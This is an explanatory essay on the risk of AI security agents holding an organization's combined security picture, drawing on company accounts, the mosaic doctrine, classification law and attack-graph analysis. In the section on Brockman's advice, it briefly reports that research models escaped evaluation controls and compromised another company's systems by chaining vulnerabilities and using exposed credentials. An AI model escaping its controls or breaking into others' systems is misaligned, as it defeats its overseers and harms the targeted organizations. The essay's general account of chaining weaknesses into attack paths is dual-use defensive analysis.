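# Aggregation risk when an AI system holds an organization's full security picture

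## The security picture and how AI systems came to hold it

An organization's security picture is the combined record of which systems it runs, how it has configured and defended them, who can access them, and which weaknesses remain unfixed. Security staff need this record to decide what to repair first. An intruder who got hold of it could skip much of the slow work of finding a way in. In 2026 a number of companies gave AI systems broad access to the material that makes up this record, so that the systems could find and repair weaknesses faster than people can.

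Intelligence agencies have long worried about aggregation, meaning that a collection of information can be more sensitive than any item in it, and US secrecy rules allow for this. A list of servers or a list of staff permissions may seem unremarkable on its own. A newer question is whether the agencies' reasoning also applies to an AI system that can read both lists, along with the source code and the list of known vulnerabilities.

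### What the picture contains

The picture has six main parts. Before AI they usually sat in different places.

| Part | What it records | Where it usually sat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset inventory | The machines, cloud services and software the organization runs, ideally with an owner for each | IT operations, cloud accounts, purchasing records |
| Configurations | How staff have set up each system. The protective settings (firewall rules, access rights, network layout, alert rules) make up the defensive configuration | Network and platform engineers |
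| Access rights | Which people and programs can reach which systems | Identity teams and the administrators of each application |
| Threat model | Where untrusted input enters, which components trust each other, what most needs protecting | Security architects' documents, or nobody's |
| Attack paths | Sequences of weaknesses and permissions that together take an intruder from a starting point to a goal | Reports by hired testers |
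| Unfixed findings | Known weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet | Scanners, issue trackers, reports from outside researchers |

OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a help page for its code-scanning product Codex Security, gives an example of a threat model that is only a few sentences long. In the example, a public interface for account changes accepts file uploads, checks identity through one internal service and writes billing changes through another, so reviewers should focus on those three places. Codex Security writes the first draft of a threat model from the code, and staff then correct it.

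Somebody has to work out the attack paths, whereas the rest of the table comes from ordinary work. Suppose a forgotten test server has a known flaw, the server's account can read a certain storage folder, and the folder contains a database password. Each fact might be a low-priority ticket in a different team's queue. The path from the internet to the database becomes visible only when someone reads the three tickets together.

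Charles Betz, an analyst at Forrester Research, told SC Magazine that some security teams build their own device records and then say, "Since we're security, we can't share our data with anybody". Betz thought this made no sense, since operations and security staff need the same basic scan, and he saw chief security officers moving towards shared data.

Several products and programmes had joined parts of the security picture before AI agents arrived. In 2018 the US standards agency NIST published a worked example for financial companies that connected physical asset tracking, IT asset information, physical security and vulnerability records, so that staff could query one system about everything they owned. The ITAM Review's *NIST Cyber Security Guide for ITAM* counted 17 tools from 15 vendors on seven operating systems in the example, which gives an idea of how scattered the material was.

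The US government tried something similar across its agencies with a programme called Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, which includes dashboards of the federal security posture. Of 23 agencies, 22 told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that the programme had helped them reduce insecure configurations and known vulnerabilities. Officials at 21 also said they had not fully implemented its network security and data protection functions. Cloud security companies also began combining security information. The tl;dr sec newsletter issue *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals* summarizes a history of the field by Scott Piper, who dates tools for checking cloud settings to 2016–2021 and a wave of broader platforms to 2021–2025. The broader platforms typically show bad settings, excessive permissions and known software flaws on one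 screen.

So these tools were joining records before capable AI existed. They mostly lacked the source code, the design documents and the discussions in tickets, because they worked from structured data and could not follow a program's logic very far.

### A few terms

A language model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, make up the model itself. Its context is the text and data that a person or program gives it to use during a task. Information needed after the task goes into stored memory, which consists of notes, indexes and files outside the model that software adds to later contexts.

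An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result, and picks the next command until the job is done or someone stops it. When a company gives an AI system "access to the code", an agent usually has a login and can pull files into its context as it needs them.

### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes in detail what happens when agents get that access across a whole company. It covers a 2026 security sprint and the permanent operation that grew out of it. For the sprint, OpenAI declared an internal code red and mobilized more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas. The agents were instances of Codex, the company's coding agent, and they followed "skills", which are reusable written instructions for a recurring job.

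The work is a loop of five steps, starting with an inventory. Agents reconcile cloud records, deployment configuration and data on who owns each service into one list. They connect each exposed endpoint to the code behind it and to an owner, and note the gaps. OpenAI began repairs before the list was complete. While Codex helped map the systems, staff gathered existing findings into a shared backlog, and teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

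During discovery, agents receive the inventory, source code, a threat model and the security policy together. They run scans and explore attack paths, and their results go into one pool of candidate vulnerabilities along with reports from other sources. This step involves nearly every part of the security picture, including the inventory, the threat model, attack paths and unfixed findings.

The pool of findings was noisy at first. Codex graded findings against a severity rubric, but its early labels were too broad and shifted with the wording of its instructions. Staff put the rubric and prompts under version control and recorded the priorities human reviewers would have chosen. They also stopped sending findings to teams until deduplication improved. Codex eventually identified 37% of findings as duplicates.

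Dynamic validation means running the suspect code as well as reading it. Agents start the application in an isolated environment and try to reproduce each suspected weakness. A finding counts as validated only if they succeed and keep the evidence. OpenAI reproduced 19.5% of findings this way and puts the false-positive rate after validation at 0.81%, but does not give the totals behind either percentage. The findings that were not reproduced are not necessarily false alarms, because OpenAI had trouble telling them apart from tests that could not run properly. For aggregation, the reproduction rate matters less than the evidence that validation adds to the record, which shows that an attack works, where a scanner's report only hints at a weakness.

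Agents then match each validated finding to an owner, using ownership records, issue trackers and the company's messaging tools, so the record now also includes who is responsible for each weak spot. At first, people had to find the right team by hand. After OpenAI turned its service and ownership data into reusable inputs, the share of assignments accepted rose to 90.6%.

In the remediation stage, Codex wrote all of the patches and tested them against running services, people reviewed the consequential ones, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of fixes. Follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had merged into the code had not reached every machine. A later Japanese version of the same page, OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, notes with its chart of urgent fixes that a report marked as complete is not evidence that anyone independently verified the deployed repair. Some reports marked as complete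 may therefore describe vulnerabilities that are still open.

All five steps share a body of context that OpenAI calls SECURITY.md, after a kind of text file that accompanies code. Each step reads it and adds what it has learned, so a later pass can start from the existing system map, ownership data and evidence. skills.sh's *Define a Security Policy* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's instructions for writing these files. A useful file gives the scanner the system's boundaries and threat model, the guarantees the code must never break, and the kinds of problem to report or ignore. A repository can have several such files, and the software determines which apply to the folder under review.

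The bulkier records are kept elsewhere. In OpenAI's architecture, the asset inventory and a findings database are separate stores on the same private network as the source code and a store of secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI discards the environments in which agents test exploits, along with everything in them, after a single run, but it keeps the stores because the loop depends on them.

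### Brockman's advice to everyone else

OpenAI wants other organizations to work this way, and the immediate reason was a security incident involving its own models. According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, its research models escaped the controls on an evaluation in July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models used exposed credentials and chained several vulnerabilities. The following month, OpenAI's president published a list of steps for defenders, which Liz Ticong (2026) covered on August 18 in *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’*.

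In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman tells companies to give a capable security agent "approved access to the codebases, infrastructure configurations, and technical documentation" that the security team needs to assess. He advises them to start with the highest-priority systems rather than wait for a company-wide rollout. He also recommends giving the agent the backlog of scanner findings, dependency alerts, security tickets, reports from outside researchers and earlier assessments. Each item is reasonable for the job, but together they come close to the definition of a security picture.

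The advice includes safeguards. For handling alerts, Brockman recommends starting with read-only access to one repository or to alerts that staff have already resolved, with a person making every decision, and automating more as confidence grows. Brockman also recommends that people keep reviewing consequential fixes. Much depends on what "approved" means, though, and Brockman does not discuss who should approve the combined access, as opposed to each part of it.

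Brockman also covers access rights, which OpenAI's account of the Defense Factory mostly leaves out. OpenAI's models continuously search for attack paths across its products and infrastructure, and they check for problems such as overly privileged identities and unintended trust between systems.

His own website, a simple static site, is a small example. He asked a public OpenAI model to assess it, and in about 15 minutes the model found 13 issues. Many were probably harmless alone, though he could imagine an attacker chaining them with other flaws. He then let the model make the repairs, which took about an hour. It used his own browser to open the control panel of the service that handles the site's traffic and changed the settings. The same system had compiled the list of weaknesses and could change the site's defences.

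### How common the practice is

Two months before Brockman wrote, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, described a comparable operation in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). It consists of two linked systems. In the first, agents map a code repository, write a threat model for it and attack the code, and a separate agent then tries to disprove each finding. Another agent follows dependencies across repositories to see whether outside input could reach the flaw. This tracing requires an index and a dependency map that cover all the repositories.

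The second system collects the surviving findings, with those of another scanner, in a single store. In June 2026 it held 13,841 findings from 145 repositories. To judge whether each flaw matters in production, an agent searches the company wiki, the issue tracker, the code history, configuration and any other source available to it. Cloudflare removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside another 1,154 findings as misfiled or low-risk, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on. Cloudflare adds that the findings came from a ring-fenced experiment and are not live, unpatched vulnerabilities. This seems slightly inconsistent with its statement that security teams are still working through the reports and applying fixes.

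No single agent at Cloudflare has all of this information in its context. The engineers began with one long session per repository, but after about an hour the context filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had already found. They moved the record into a database and now keep each agent's context below a quarter of its capacity. Agents can also use a wishlist to request things such as a virtual machine or production configuration files, and a person decides whether to supply them. Agents had written to the wishlist 25,472 times by June. Cloudflare presents it as a useful channel for feedback, but it also creates steady pressure to widen the agents' access.

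Smaller companies have built similar systems. Ramp's agents found and fixed about 100 security issues in six days, according to tl;dr sec's summary. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs four security agents that share a store of findings. One of them checks daily whether the code still satisfies properties that should always hold.

The largest numbers come from Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners had scanned their codebases with Claude Mythos Preview and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

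Vendors now also sell this combined picture. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers customers a loop of inventory, discovery, validation, assignment and repair, and $1 billion in credits for defenders. Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation inspects code that customers authorize it to see and connects the findings to their live traffic, their security events and the controls that can block an attack. One supplier may therefore hold a good part of the picture for many organizations. Outsiders are also joining the work inside the labs. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would take part in its next sprint and use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences.

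### The argument

These developments suggest a case for treating such an AI system as a security problem in its own right. The case has five premises:

1. The whole security picture is more dangerous in the wrong hands than its parts are separately.
2. AI systems now hold the whole picture.
3. The holder can lose it.
4. The organization should therefore protect the holder above any single part.
5. Dividing the picture costs less than it saves.

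Premise 4 follows partly from the first three, but it could be false even if they are true, for instance if the extra protection slowed repairs too much. The companies' descriptions of their own practice are directly relevant only to premise 2, and they support a narrower version of it than its wording suggests.

At OpenAI and Cloudflare, AI systems work from joined records that cover most of the six parts of the security picture. "System" here means the model together with its stores and logins. Neither company describes a model with the entire picture in its context at once, and Cloudflare designed its agents to avoid anything close to that. The records also don't cover the whole picture. OpenAI's agents note gaps in the inventory, and its account barely mentions firewall and alert rules, although Brockman reports that AI makes the first assessment of almost all security alerts.

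OpenAI, Cloudflare and Anthropic all sell products of the kind they describe and gain from making the coverage sound broad, which is some reason to distrust their accounts. The direction of the bias is not obvious, though, because a company has little to gain from advertising that it has put its weaknesses in one place. The accounts also mention the inventory, the findings database and the agent that searches the wiki only as supporting infrastructure, while describing something else.

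Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. Ramp and Cursor describe agents that work mainly on source code and findings. Anthropic's roughly 200 partners show that code scanning by powerful models is widespread, but the programme's figures do not show how many partners have also connected access rights or network layout. More organizations will probably connect such data, since OpenAI's six-week plan has newcomers link systems, code and owners and then keep the links current. For a water company that joined Glasswing in June, however, the public evidence shows only that a model scans its code.

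## The mosaic doctrine and classification by compilation

The argument's first premise is that the whole security picture is more dangerous than its parts. US agencies have made much the same claim about government records for more than fifty years. Under the mosaic doctrine, an agency may withhold a harmless-looking fact because an adversary could combine it with others and learn something important. A related rule, classification by compilation, lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items.

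Agencies usually invoke the mosaic doctrine in court to defend withholding information, and they do not need to know exactly what the adversary already has. The compilation rule applies to a whole collection and has a written test, so it is easier to try out on an AI system's records.

### What the courts accepted

*United States v. Marchetti* (1972) concerned Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who wanted to write about the agency. A federal appeals court enforced his secrecy agreement, so he had to show the CIA his manuscripts before publication. The judges declined to check the CIA's classification decisions because a detail that looks trivial to an outsider can matter a great deal to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Their point was mostly about the limits of judges, who usually don't see the surrounding material that an intelligence officer sees. The court did not examine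 whether any particular combination of facts was dangerous.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over government surveillance, and the government refused to confirm whether the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the refusal under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The judges described modern intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger espionage. On this view, even confirming or denying that one person's messages were intercepted could add a useful piece to the mosaic.

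The Supreme Court took up the reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The requesters wanted to know which researchers and institutions had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of research into controlling human behaviour. The Court let the CIA withhold researchers' names to protect intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold institutions' names, because an observer might identify a researcher from the institution. That is the most concrete inference feared in any of these cases. The decision rested on a 1947 statute on protecting sources, not directly on the classification rules.

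Later cases were often vaguer. David Pozen's 2005 article on the doctrine's history found that agencies began asserting it more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to the Yale Law Journal's *David E. Pozen* page. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), an appeals court let the government close every deportation hearing it considered of "special interest" to its terrorism investigation. In a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen called this perhaps the most egregious use of the doctrine, because the court approved a blanket closure without looking at what might come out in any one hearing. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks, accepting that a full list could show terrorists how the investigation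 was going.

Courts have also accepted the idea when it worked against the government. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for a month was a search under the Constitution, because the whole record of his movements revealed far more than any single trip. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes the passage where the judges borrowed the "broad view of the scene" line from *Sims*. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of the approach, as Just Security notes. *Maynard* is in one way closer to the AI case than the secrecy rulings are, because the court was concerned with what a single holder could see in a record it had compiled itself.

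### The written test

The current rule on compilations comes from President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. The association has to pass two tests:

1. It meets the order's standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

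The first test incorporates the four general conditions for classifying anything. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories. Its unauthorized disclosure must also be reasonably likely to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. One category covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, which comes close to describing a security picture.

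For example, a public notice might name the units training at a base, and a fuel contract might give unusual delivery dates. If the two together show when a unit will leave for a secret operation, the departure date is the additional association. Neither document contains that date, which could itself qualify for classification. A binder of a thousand public notices that revealed no such connection would not meet the test, even if a foreign analyst found it convenient. The order also directs officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

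This is narrower than the reasoning in *North Jersey Media*. The official must be able to identify a relationship, and a general fear of what someone might piece together is not enough.

The order was still in force in 2026. The Department of Justice notes in the classified-records section of its FOIA guide that the Trump and Biden administrations retained it. *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, a summer 2026 commentary by the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, also treats it as current law.

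AI may soon help to apply the mosaic doctrine. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small-scale trial of an automated classification system within six months. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that if the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. The article also describes an "aggregate" risk that faster declassification may give adversaries more fragments they could combine to work out something sensitive. An AI that could compare many documents might catch such combinations better than officials who review one document at a time, but it would need to hold a large part of the collection itself.

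### Can the adversary assemble it anyway?

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear research and production site at Oak Ridge, made the most thorough argument against classifying compilations. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), he argued that a collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler has added something of substance.

He starts from what the Department of Energy's classifiers called the keystone principle. If a photograph is secret and someone cuts it into puzzle pieces, at least one piece must also be secret, or anyone could put the photograph back together. So if a set of unclassified pieces reveals a secret, somebody made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to find the key piece and classify it. Classifying the assembled puzzle does little, because an adversary can collect the same pieces and assemble them. The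 government then pays for protection that doesn't work, and people stop taking classification seriously. A Pentagon committee had complained in 1956 that classifying compilations was an "attempt to do the impossible".

Quist distinguished two kinds of compilation. In the simpler kind, which a clerk could do, the compiler only gathers and arranges existing facts, as in a township map drawn from public land records. In the other kind, the compiler adds substantive value, such as by choosing only the reliable data or commenting on how accurate each item is. Officials should classify this second kind if the added information is secret itself or becomes secret when combined with the rest.

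Quist also considered an exception for simple compilations that take a great deal of work. Officials sometimes classify scientific data because an adversary would need large resources to reproduce it, and the Manhattan Project used a guideline of 15 person-years. Quist rejected the exception for clerical work because he reasoned that the scientific rule rewards expertise, and that labour alone mostly doesn't qualify for protection under copyright and trade secret law either.

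Under the Pentagon's regulation, a compilation of unclassified items should normally stay unclassified, except where the combination provides an "added factor". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, the fact that a list is complete can be sensitive, and so can the fact that it represents an official evaluation. An adversary who compiles the same list independently may still not know whether anything is missing or wrong.

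The Army gave another reply in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). A reporter had requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units, and an Army regulation stated that the ratings of single units were unclassified. The trial judge pointed out that different people could request the ratings one at a time. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt early and stopped it. An appeals court sided with the Army, though Quist thought the ruling rested mostly on the Army's word that it had always treated the ratings as secret. Whatever the ruling's basis, collecting pieces from a watchful owner is slower and riskier than taking the complete set.

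Other rulings depended on what was already public and what the compiler had added. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), an appeals court accepted the compilation theory for bulletins listing defence research reports, but sent the case back, partly to find out how many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a judge let the council withhold a chronological list of study titles, including the unclassified ones. The judge left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order, apparently because the titles would reveal less without their dates.

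Classifiers also disagreed about where a collection becomes sensitive. A later chapter version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* describes guidance that classified a "substantially complete" list of certain communications security materials but left single inventory reports unclassified. Nobody had settled whether "substantially complete" meant 75% or 99%. Similarly, if the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, it is unclear how to classify the locations of 23 or 499.

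Quist's objection is strong against a simple list of public facts but weaker where time matters. A flaw may go unfixed for only a few weeks, so a finished list that saves an intruder two months of clerical work could determine whether the attack happens. Attackers who use AI to assemble the list themselves will save less time.

The objection hardly applies to the records that OpenAI and Cloudflare describe, because their agents discard duplicates, judge severity and try to disprove or reproduce findings. This work adds substantive value in Quist's sense, and a reproduced exploit resembles the commission's "official evaluation".

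### A doctrine without an obvious limit

In an interview with WNYC Studios, Pozen complained that the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything", though he did not deny that harmless facts can combine into harmful ones. A requester has almost nothing to rebut because neither the adversary nor how it might use the information is known, so an agency with a weak case has a reason to invoke the theory. Pozen added that people always combine what they learn with what they already know, so every such case is a mosaic case, and judges should not scrutinize a claim less closely because an agency uses the word.

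In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) finds the factual claim uncontroversial but says it becomes controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep private. The five-premise argument has the same gap between the factual claim and its use. Jaffer would probably grant premise 1, which is a factual claim, in general form, but that does not settle how much protection premise 4 can require.

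The government responds that agencies know more than judges about what an adversary could do with a fact. The Department of Justice notes that courts treat any prediction of harm as speculative to some extent, and that one appeals court called it "overstepping" to demand proof of actual harm. The agency's judgment has to be reasonable, specific, plausible and in good faith. The government's point about prediction is fair, since nobody can show the damage from a release that hasn't happened, but it gives judges no way to recognize a bad mosaic claim.

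Judges seem to defer heavily. Brinkerhoff and Listwa (2018) put the government's win rate in FOIA lawsuits at 90%, against 60% to 70% in ordinary challenges to agency decisions, even though FOIA requires courts to decide such cases afresh. The 90% figure covers all FOIA suits, not just those involving mosaic claims, and may partly reflect which cases requesters choose to bring. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) studied how courts review the national security exemption specifically and discussed remedies including special courts and laws requiring judges to inspect the disputed records in private.

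The government does not always win. As of 2005, Pozen knew of one FOIA case in which the mosaic theory had failed. Gerstein, a reporter, asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that delay notice to the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt to the pattern, but the court did its own analysis and ordered release. In *Rosenberg v. Department of Defense*, a 2018 case about detainees, a judge reviewed the records by type and found that releasing some, but not others, would likely cause harm.

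The FBI once tried to test the mosaic theory. According to Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit, FBI director William Webster described the test, called "Operation Mosaic", in a 1982 article. The test concerned seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. Requesters later sued for the FBI's records on its use of the theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the bureau had not properly explained why it considered some files irrelevant or how it knew that others had been destroyed.

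### Sean Gorman's map

In 2003 officials became concerned about a map of the fibre-optic networks that connect American businesses. Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, had built it from public sources. The map could show where many cables run close together and which industries depend on them, so a reader could look for places where a little damage would do a lot of harm.

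The map does well on the aggregation part of the test. A single permit or company web page shows one route, and the weak points that routes share appear only when someone overlays the routes. Those weak points are an additional association, and they could fall under the category for infrastructure vulnerabilities. An official could probably also describe the damage.

Gorman's map fails on control because a student's map of privately owned cables was not government information unless an agency had commissioned it. Quist's practical objection also applies with some force. If a student could make the map from public material, a foreign intelligence service presumably could too, and classifying Gorman's copy would have left the sources public. But Gorman added analysis that the sources lacked, and his finished map would have saved an attacker that work. Restricting it might have delayed an attacker,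 but it could not have kept the underlying facts secret.

### Firewall rules, a staff directory and a patch list

Three files from an ordinary company illustrate the risk. The firewall rules show that the internet can reach the payroll server. The patch list shows that the server lacks a fix for a serious flaw. The staff directory names the person who runs it and that person's manager. Someone with all three files knows about a probable way in and whom to impersonate if it fails, but could not learn this from any one of them.

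| Condition in the order | Gorman's map | The company's files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An association the single items do not reveal | Yes, the shared weak points | Yes, an exposed and unpatched server and the person who runs it |
| A listed category | Probably | Only if the systems relate to national security |
| Describable damage to national security | Plausible | Unlikely for most firms |
| Government ownership, production or control | Apparently not | No, unless the firm does the work for an agency |
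| A decision by an authorized official | No | No |

The company's files are also harder to collect than the pieces of the map, which Quist's adversary could gather freely. Parts of the staff directory may be on a networking site, but outsiders should not be able to read the firewall rules or the patch list. An intruder would have to steal those from several places, so keeping them apart does create an obstacle, and joining them removes it.

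A collection of items that are already classified may be the closer analogy for an AI system that holds an organization's full security picture. Quist describes the accepted rule, which gives such a collection the classification level of its most sensitive item. He also considered a rule that adds up the damage from each item. If releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and releasing a Secret item does 100, then 100 different Confidential items should together count as Secret. He found this rule sound in theory but recommended against it, because an employee cleared only for Confidential material could exceed the Secret threshold by reading two reports, one with 60 Confidential items and another with 50.

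Premise 4 requires something like the rule Quist rejected, since it would protect the holder at a higher level than any single part. An agent that reads low-priority tickets all day would soon pass any numerical threshold, and so would many human engineers. The test in section 1.7(e) avoids this problem because it requires a particular relationship. A company applying that test would give extra protection to records that state an attack path or confirm an exploit, without treating every large collection of tickets as secret.

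### Who may classify

A private company such as OpenAI or a water company can use this reasoning, but it has no legal power to classify its own security picture. Obama's Executive Order 13526 reserved original classification for the president, the vice president, agency heads and other designated officials. A company can mark its security picture secret, but that marking alone would not make a leak of it a leak of classified information.

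Government contractors are a partial exception. A contractor that produces information it believes needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An AI lab that runs a system for a defence agency could therefore hold some classifiable material about that system. The agency would still make the decision, and the exception would not cover the lab's other systems.

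Companies have contracts, access controls and trade secret law instead. Quist cites a 1965 appeals court ruling that a unique combination of parts that are each public can be a trade secret if the combination gives a competitive advantage. It is not clear that a list of a company's own weaknesses would qualify, since it is mainly valuable to people who want to break in.

The Pentagon has also sought protection outside the classification system, asking Congress in June 2026 for power to withhold unclassified information that would reveal exploitable vulnerabilities in its operations. Its draft, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*, would require the defence secretary to weigh the public interest against the harm and to give written reasons. The draft has no equivalent of the additional-association test. The Reporters Committee objects that the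 secretary alone could decide what qualifies, without the limits on classification. The 2009 order, for example, bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

A company that applies the mosaic argument to its own records has no such limits unless it writes its own. It could cite aggregation to refuse an auditor, a customer or an outside researcher who asks how many serious flaws remain unfixed, and in most cases no judge would review the refusal.

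## When the whole reveals more than its parts

Courts accepted the mosaic doctrine mostly on the agencies' word, so premise 1, that the whole security picture is more dangerous than its parts, still needs testing. Computer scientists faced a similar question in the 1980s, when the US military wanted databases that could serve users with different clearances. They had to distinguish aggregation from inference, which people who talk about mosaics often confuse.

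### The telephone directory

Database researchers used "aggregation" for cases where an official decides that a collection deserves a higher classification than any item in it. In inference, a user works out a protected fact from other facts that the user is allowed to see. *NCSC Technical Report*, a US government guide to database security from the 1990s by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, treats inference as the vulnerability and aggregation rules as one control against it. An official therefore needs a reason for an aggregation rule, usually some inference that the official wants to prevent.

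The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, which Ashby and colleagues credit to Lunt (1989), in *Aggregation and Inference*. Each entry is unclassified, but the agency classifies the whole book. The agency might want to protect the size of its staff, the strength of a particular office, or the fact that it employs people with some unusual skill, and the right rule depends on which. A directory with every name blacked out would still reveal the total headcount, but if the secret is that one particular person works there, the agency could delete that person's entry and release the rest.

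Other researchers had the same suspicion about rules based on size. At a 1991 workshop, Victoria Ashby described Army systems where more than five records together were secret and fewer were unclassified (papers collected in Burns 1993, *Research Directions in Database Security IV*). According to Lunt's summary of the workshop, some participants thought the real secret was whatever a reader could infer from the records, not the set itself. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argued that database owners should be able to name the specific secrets they want to protect.

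In some cases, though, the size of the collection does matter. Ashby and colleagues describe a communications network in which knowing about one or two broken circuits would do little to help an adversary, but a list of all the broken circuits could show that the network temporarily depends on a single remaining link. The list has to be complete, or nearly so, because an adversary with only part of it cannot tell which other links still work.

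Sometimes two or three facts are enough to reveal something sensitive. An employee's name and a salary figure can each be harmless until they are paired. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in *Cryptologic Quarterly*, makes a similar point about people working under cover. A cover story has to include some true details, and checking that each one is unclassified isn't enough, because an attacker can use them to derive something classified.

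A security picture contains all these types of material. A long list of unfixed findings resembles the telephone directory, and it is similarly unclear exactly what the owner fears. The link between a vulnerable server and the person who runs it is more like the link between a name and a salary. An attack path is inferred from several different kinds of record, and it best supports premise 1 because an intruder can use a complete path to reach a place that a hundred unrelated findings might not lead to.

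### How single weaknesses combine

Security engineers find these paths with attack graphs, which are diagrams of the ways an intruder could combine weaknesses to reach a goal. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) explains the method with a small company network. To take over the company's web server from the internet, an attacker needs network access to the right port, a service running on that port, and an exploitable flaw in the service. The attacker can then use the web server to reach a database that is not directly accessible from the internet.

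The graph joins conditions with "and" where an attack needs all of them, and alternatives with "or" where any one would do. *Ontology-based Attack Graph Enrichment* (2022) gives the same rule in general form, and *Safety Graph* (2026) still defines an attack graph this way in a study of attacks on industrial equipment.

Some attacks require a long chain of vulnerabilities. *Graphene* (2023) gives the example of an attack that starts in Apple's Safari browser and requires six vulnerabilities to reach the kernel, the core of the macOS operating system. Someone who knows only five may be able to do some damage, but cannot reach the kernel by that route.

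There may be other routes, though. In another of Singhal and Ou's examples, a malicious user at a workstation can take over a database server in three ways. The longest has five steps and passes through a file server, while the shortest has three and goes directly to the database server. An attacker who knows the short route doesn't need the facts behind the long one. This matters for premise 1 because a partial leak is less useful if an attacker needs every fact on a route, but more useful if any of several routes will work.

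Defenders need the combined view too. In their company network, Singhal and Ou assign a probability of 0.2 to the web server exploit and 0.6 to the database exploit. If the attacker's only route requires both, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The database flaw has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, but it adds little risk because it is hard to reach.

Singhal and Ou then add employees' workstations, which can also reach the database, and the risk to the database rises to 0.47. Simple multiplication no longer works because the routes share steps and can loop back on themselves, so they use a more elaborate method. Patching the web server lowers the risk only to 0.43, while patching the workstations lowers it to 0.12. An administrator who looked at the flaws one at a time would have no good way of knowing this. An intruder could use the same information to decide where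 to start that a defender would use to decide what to repair first.

### A path that needs five facts

Suppose the earlier path from a forgotten test server to a database depends on five facts: the server's address, its flaw, its account, the storage folder, and the database that the password opens. An attacker who knows all five can follow the path, but missing any one of them would leave the attacker stuck at that step.

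If a random half of the organization's records leaks, each fact has an even chance of being included, so the probability that the leak contains all five facts in the path is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A leak of all the records is certain to contain them. Leaking half the records is therefore about a thirtieth as dangerous as leaking all of them, which seems to fully confirm premise 1.

Attackers also do their own research. Let q be the probability that an attacker finds any given fact without a leak. With no leak, the attacker completes the path with probability q⁵. After a random half of the facts leaks, the attacker has each fact, either from the leak or from searching, with probability 0.5 + 0.5q, and completes the path with probability (0.5 + 0.5q)⁵.

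| Chance of finding each fact unaided (q) | Path complete with no leak | After a random half leaks | After everything leaks | Added by the half leak | Added by the full leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 3 points | 100 points |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 11 points | almost 100 points |
| 0.6 | 8% | 33% | 100% | 25 points | 92 points |
| 0.9 | 59% | 77% | 100% | 18 points | 41 points |

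A full leak adds less danger as attackers improve. At q = 0.6, it raises the attacker's chance of completing the path by 92 percentage points, but at q = 0.9 it adds only 41, because the attacker would probably have completed the path anyway.

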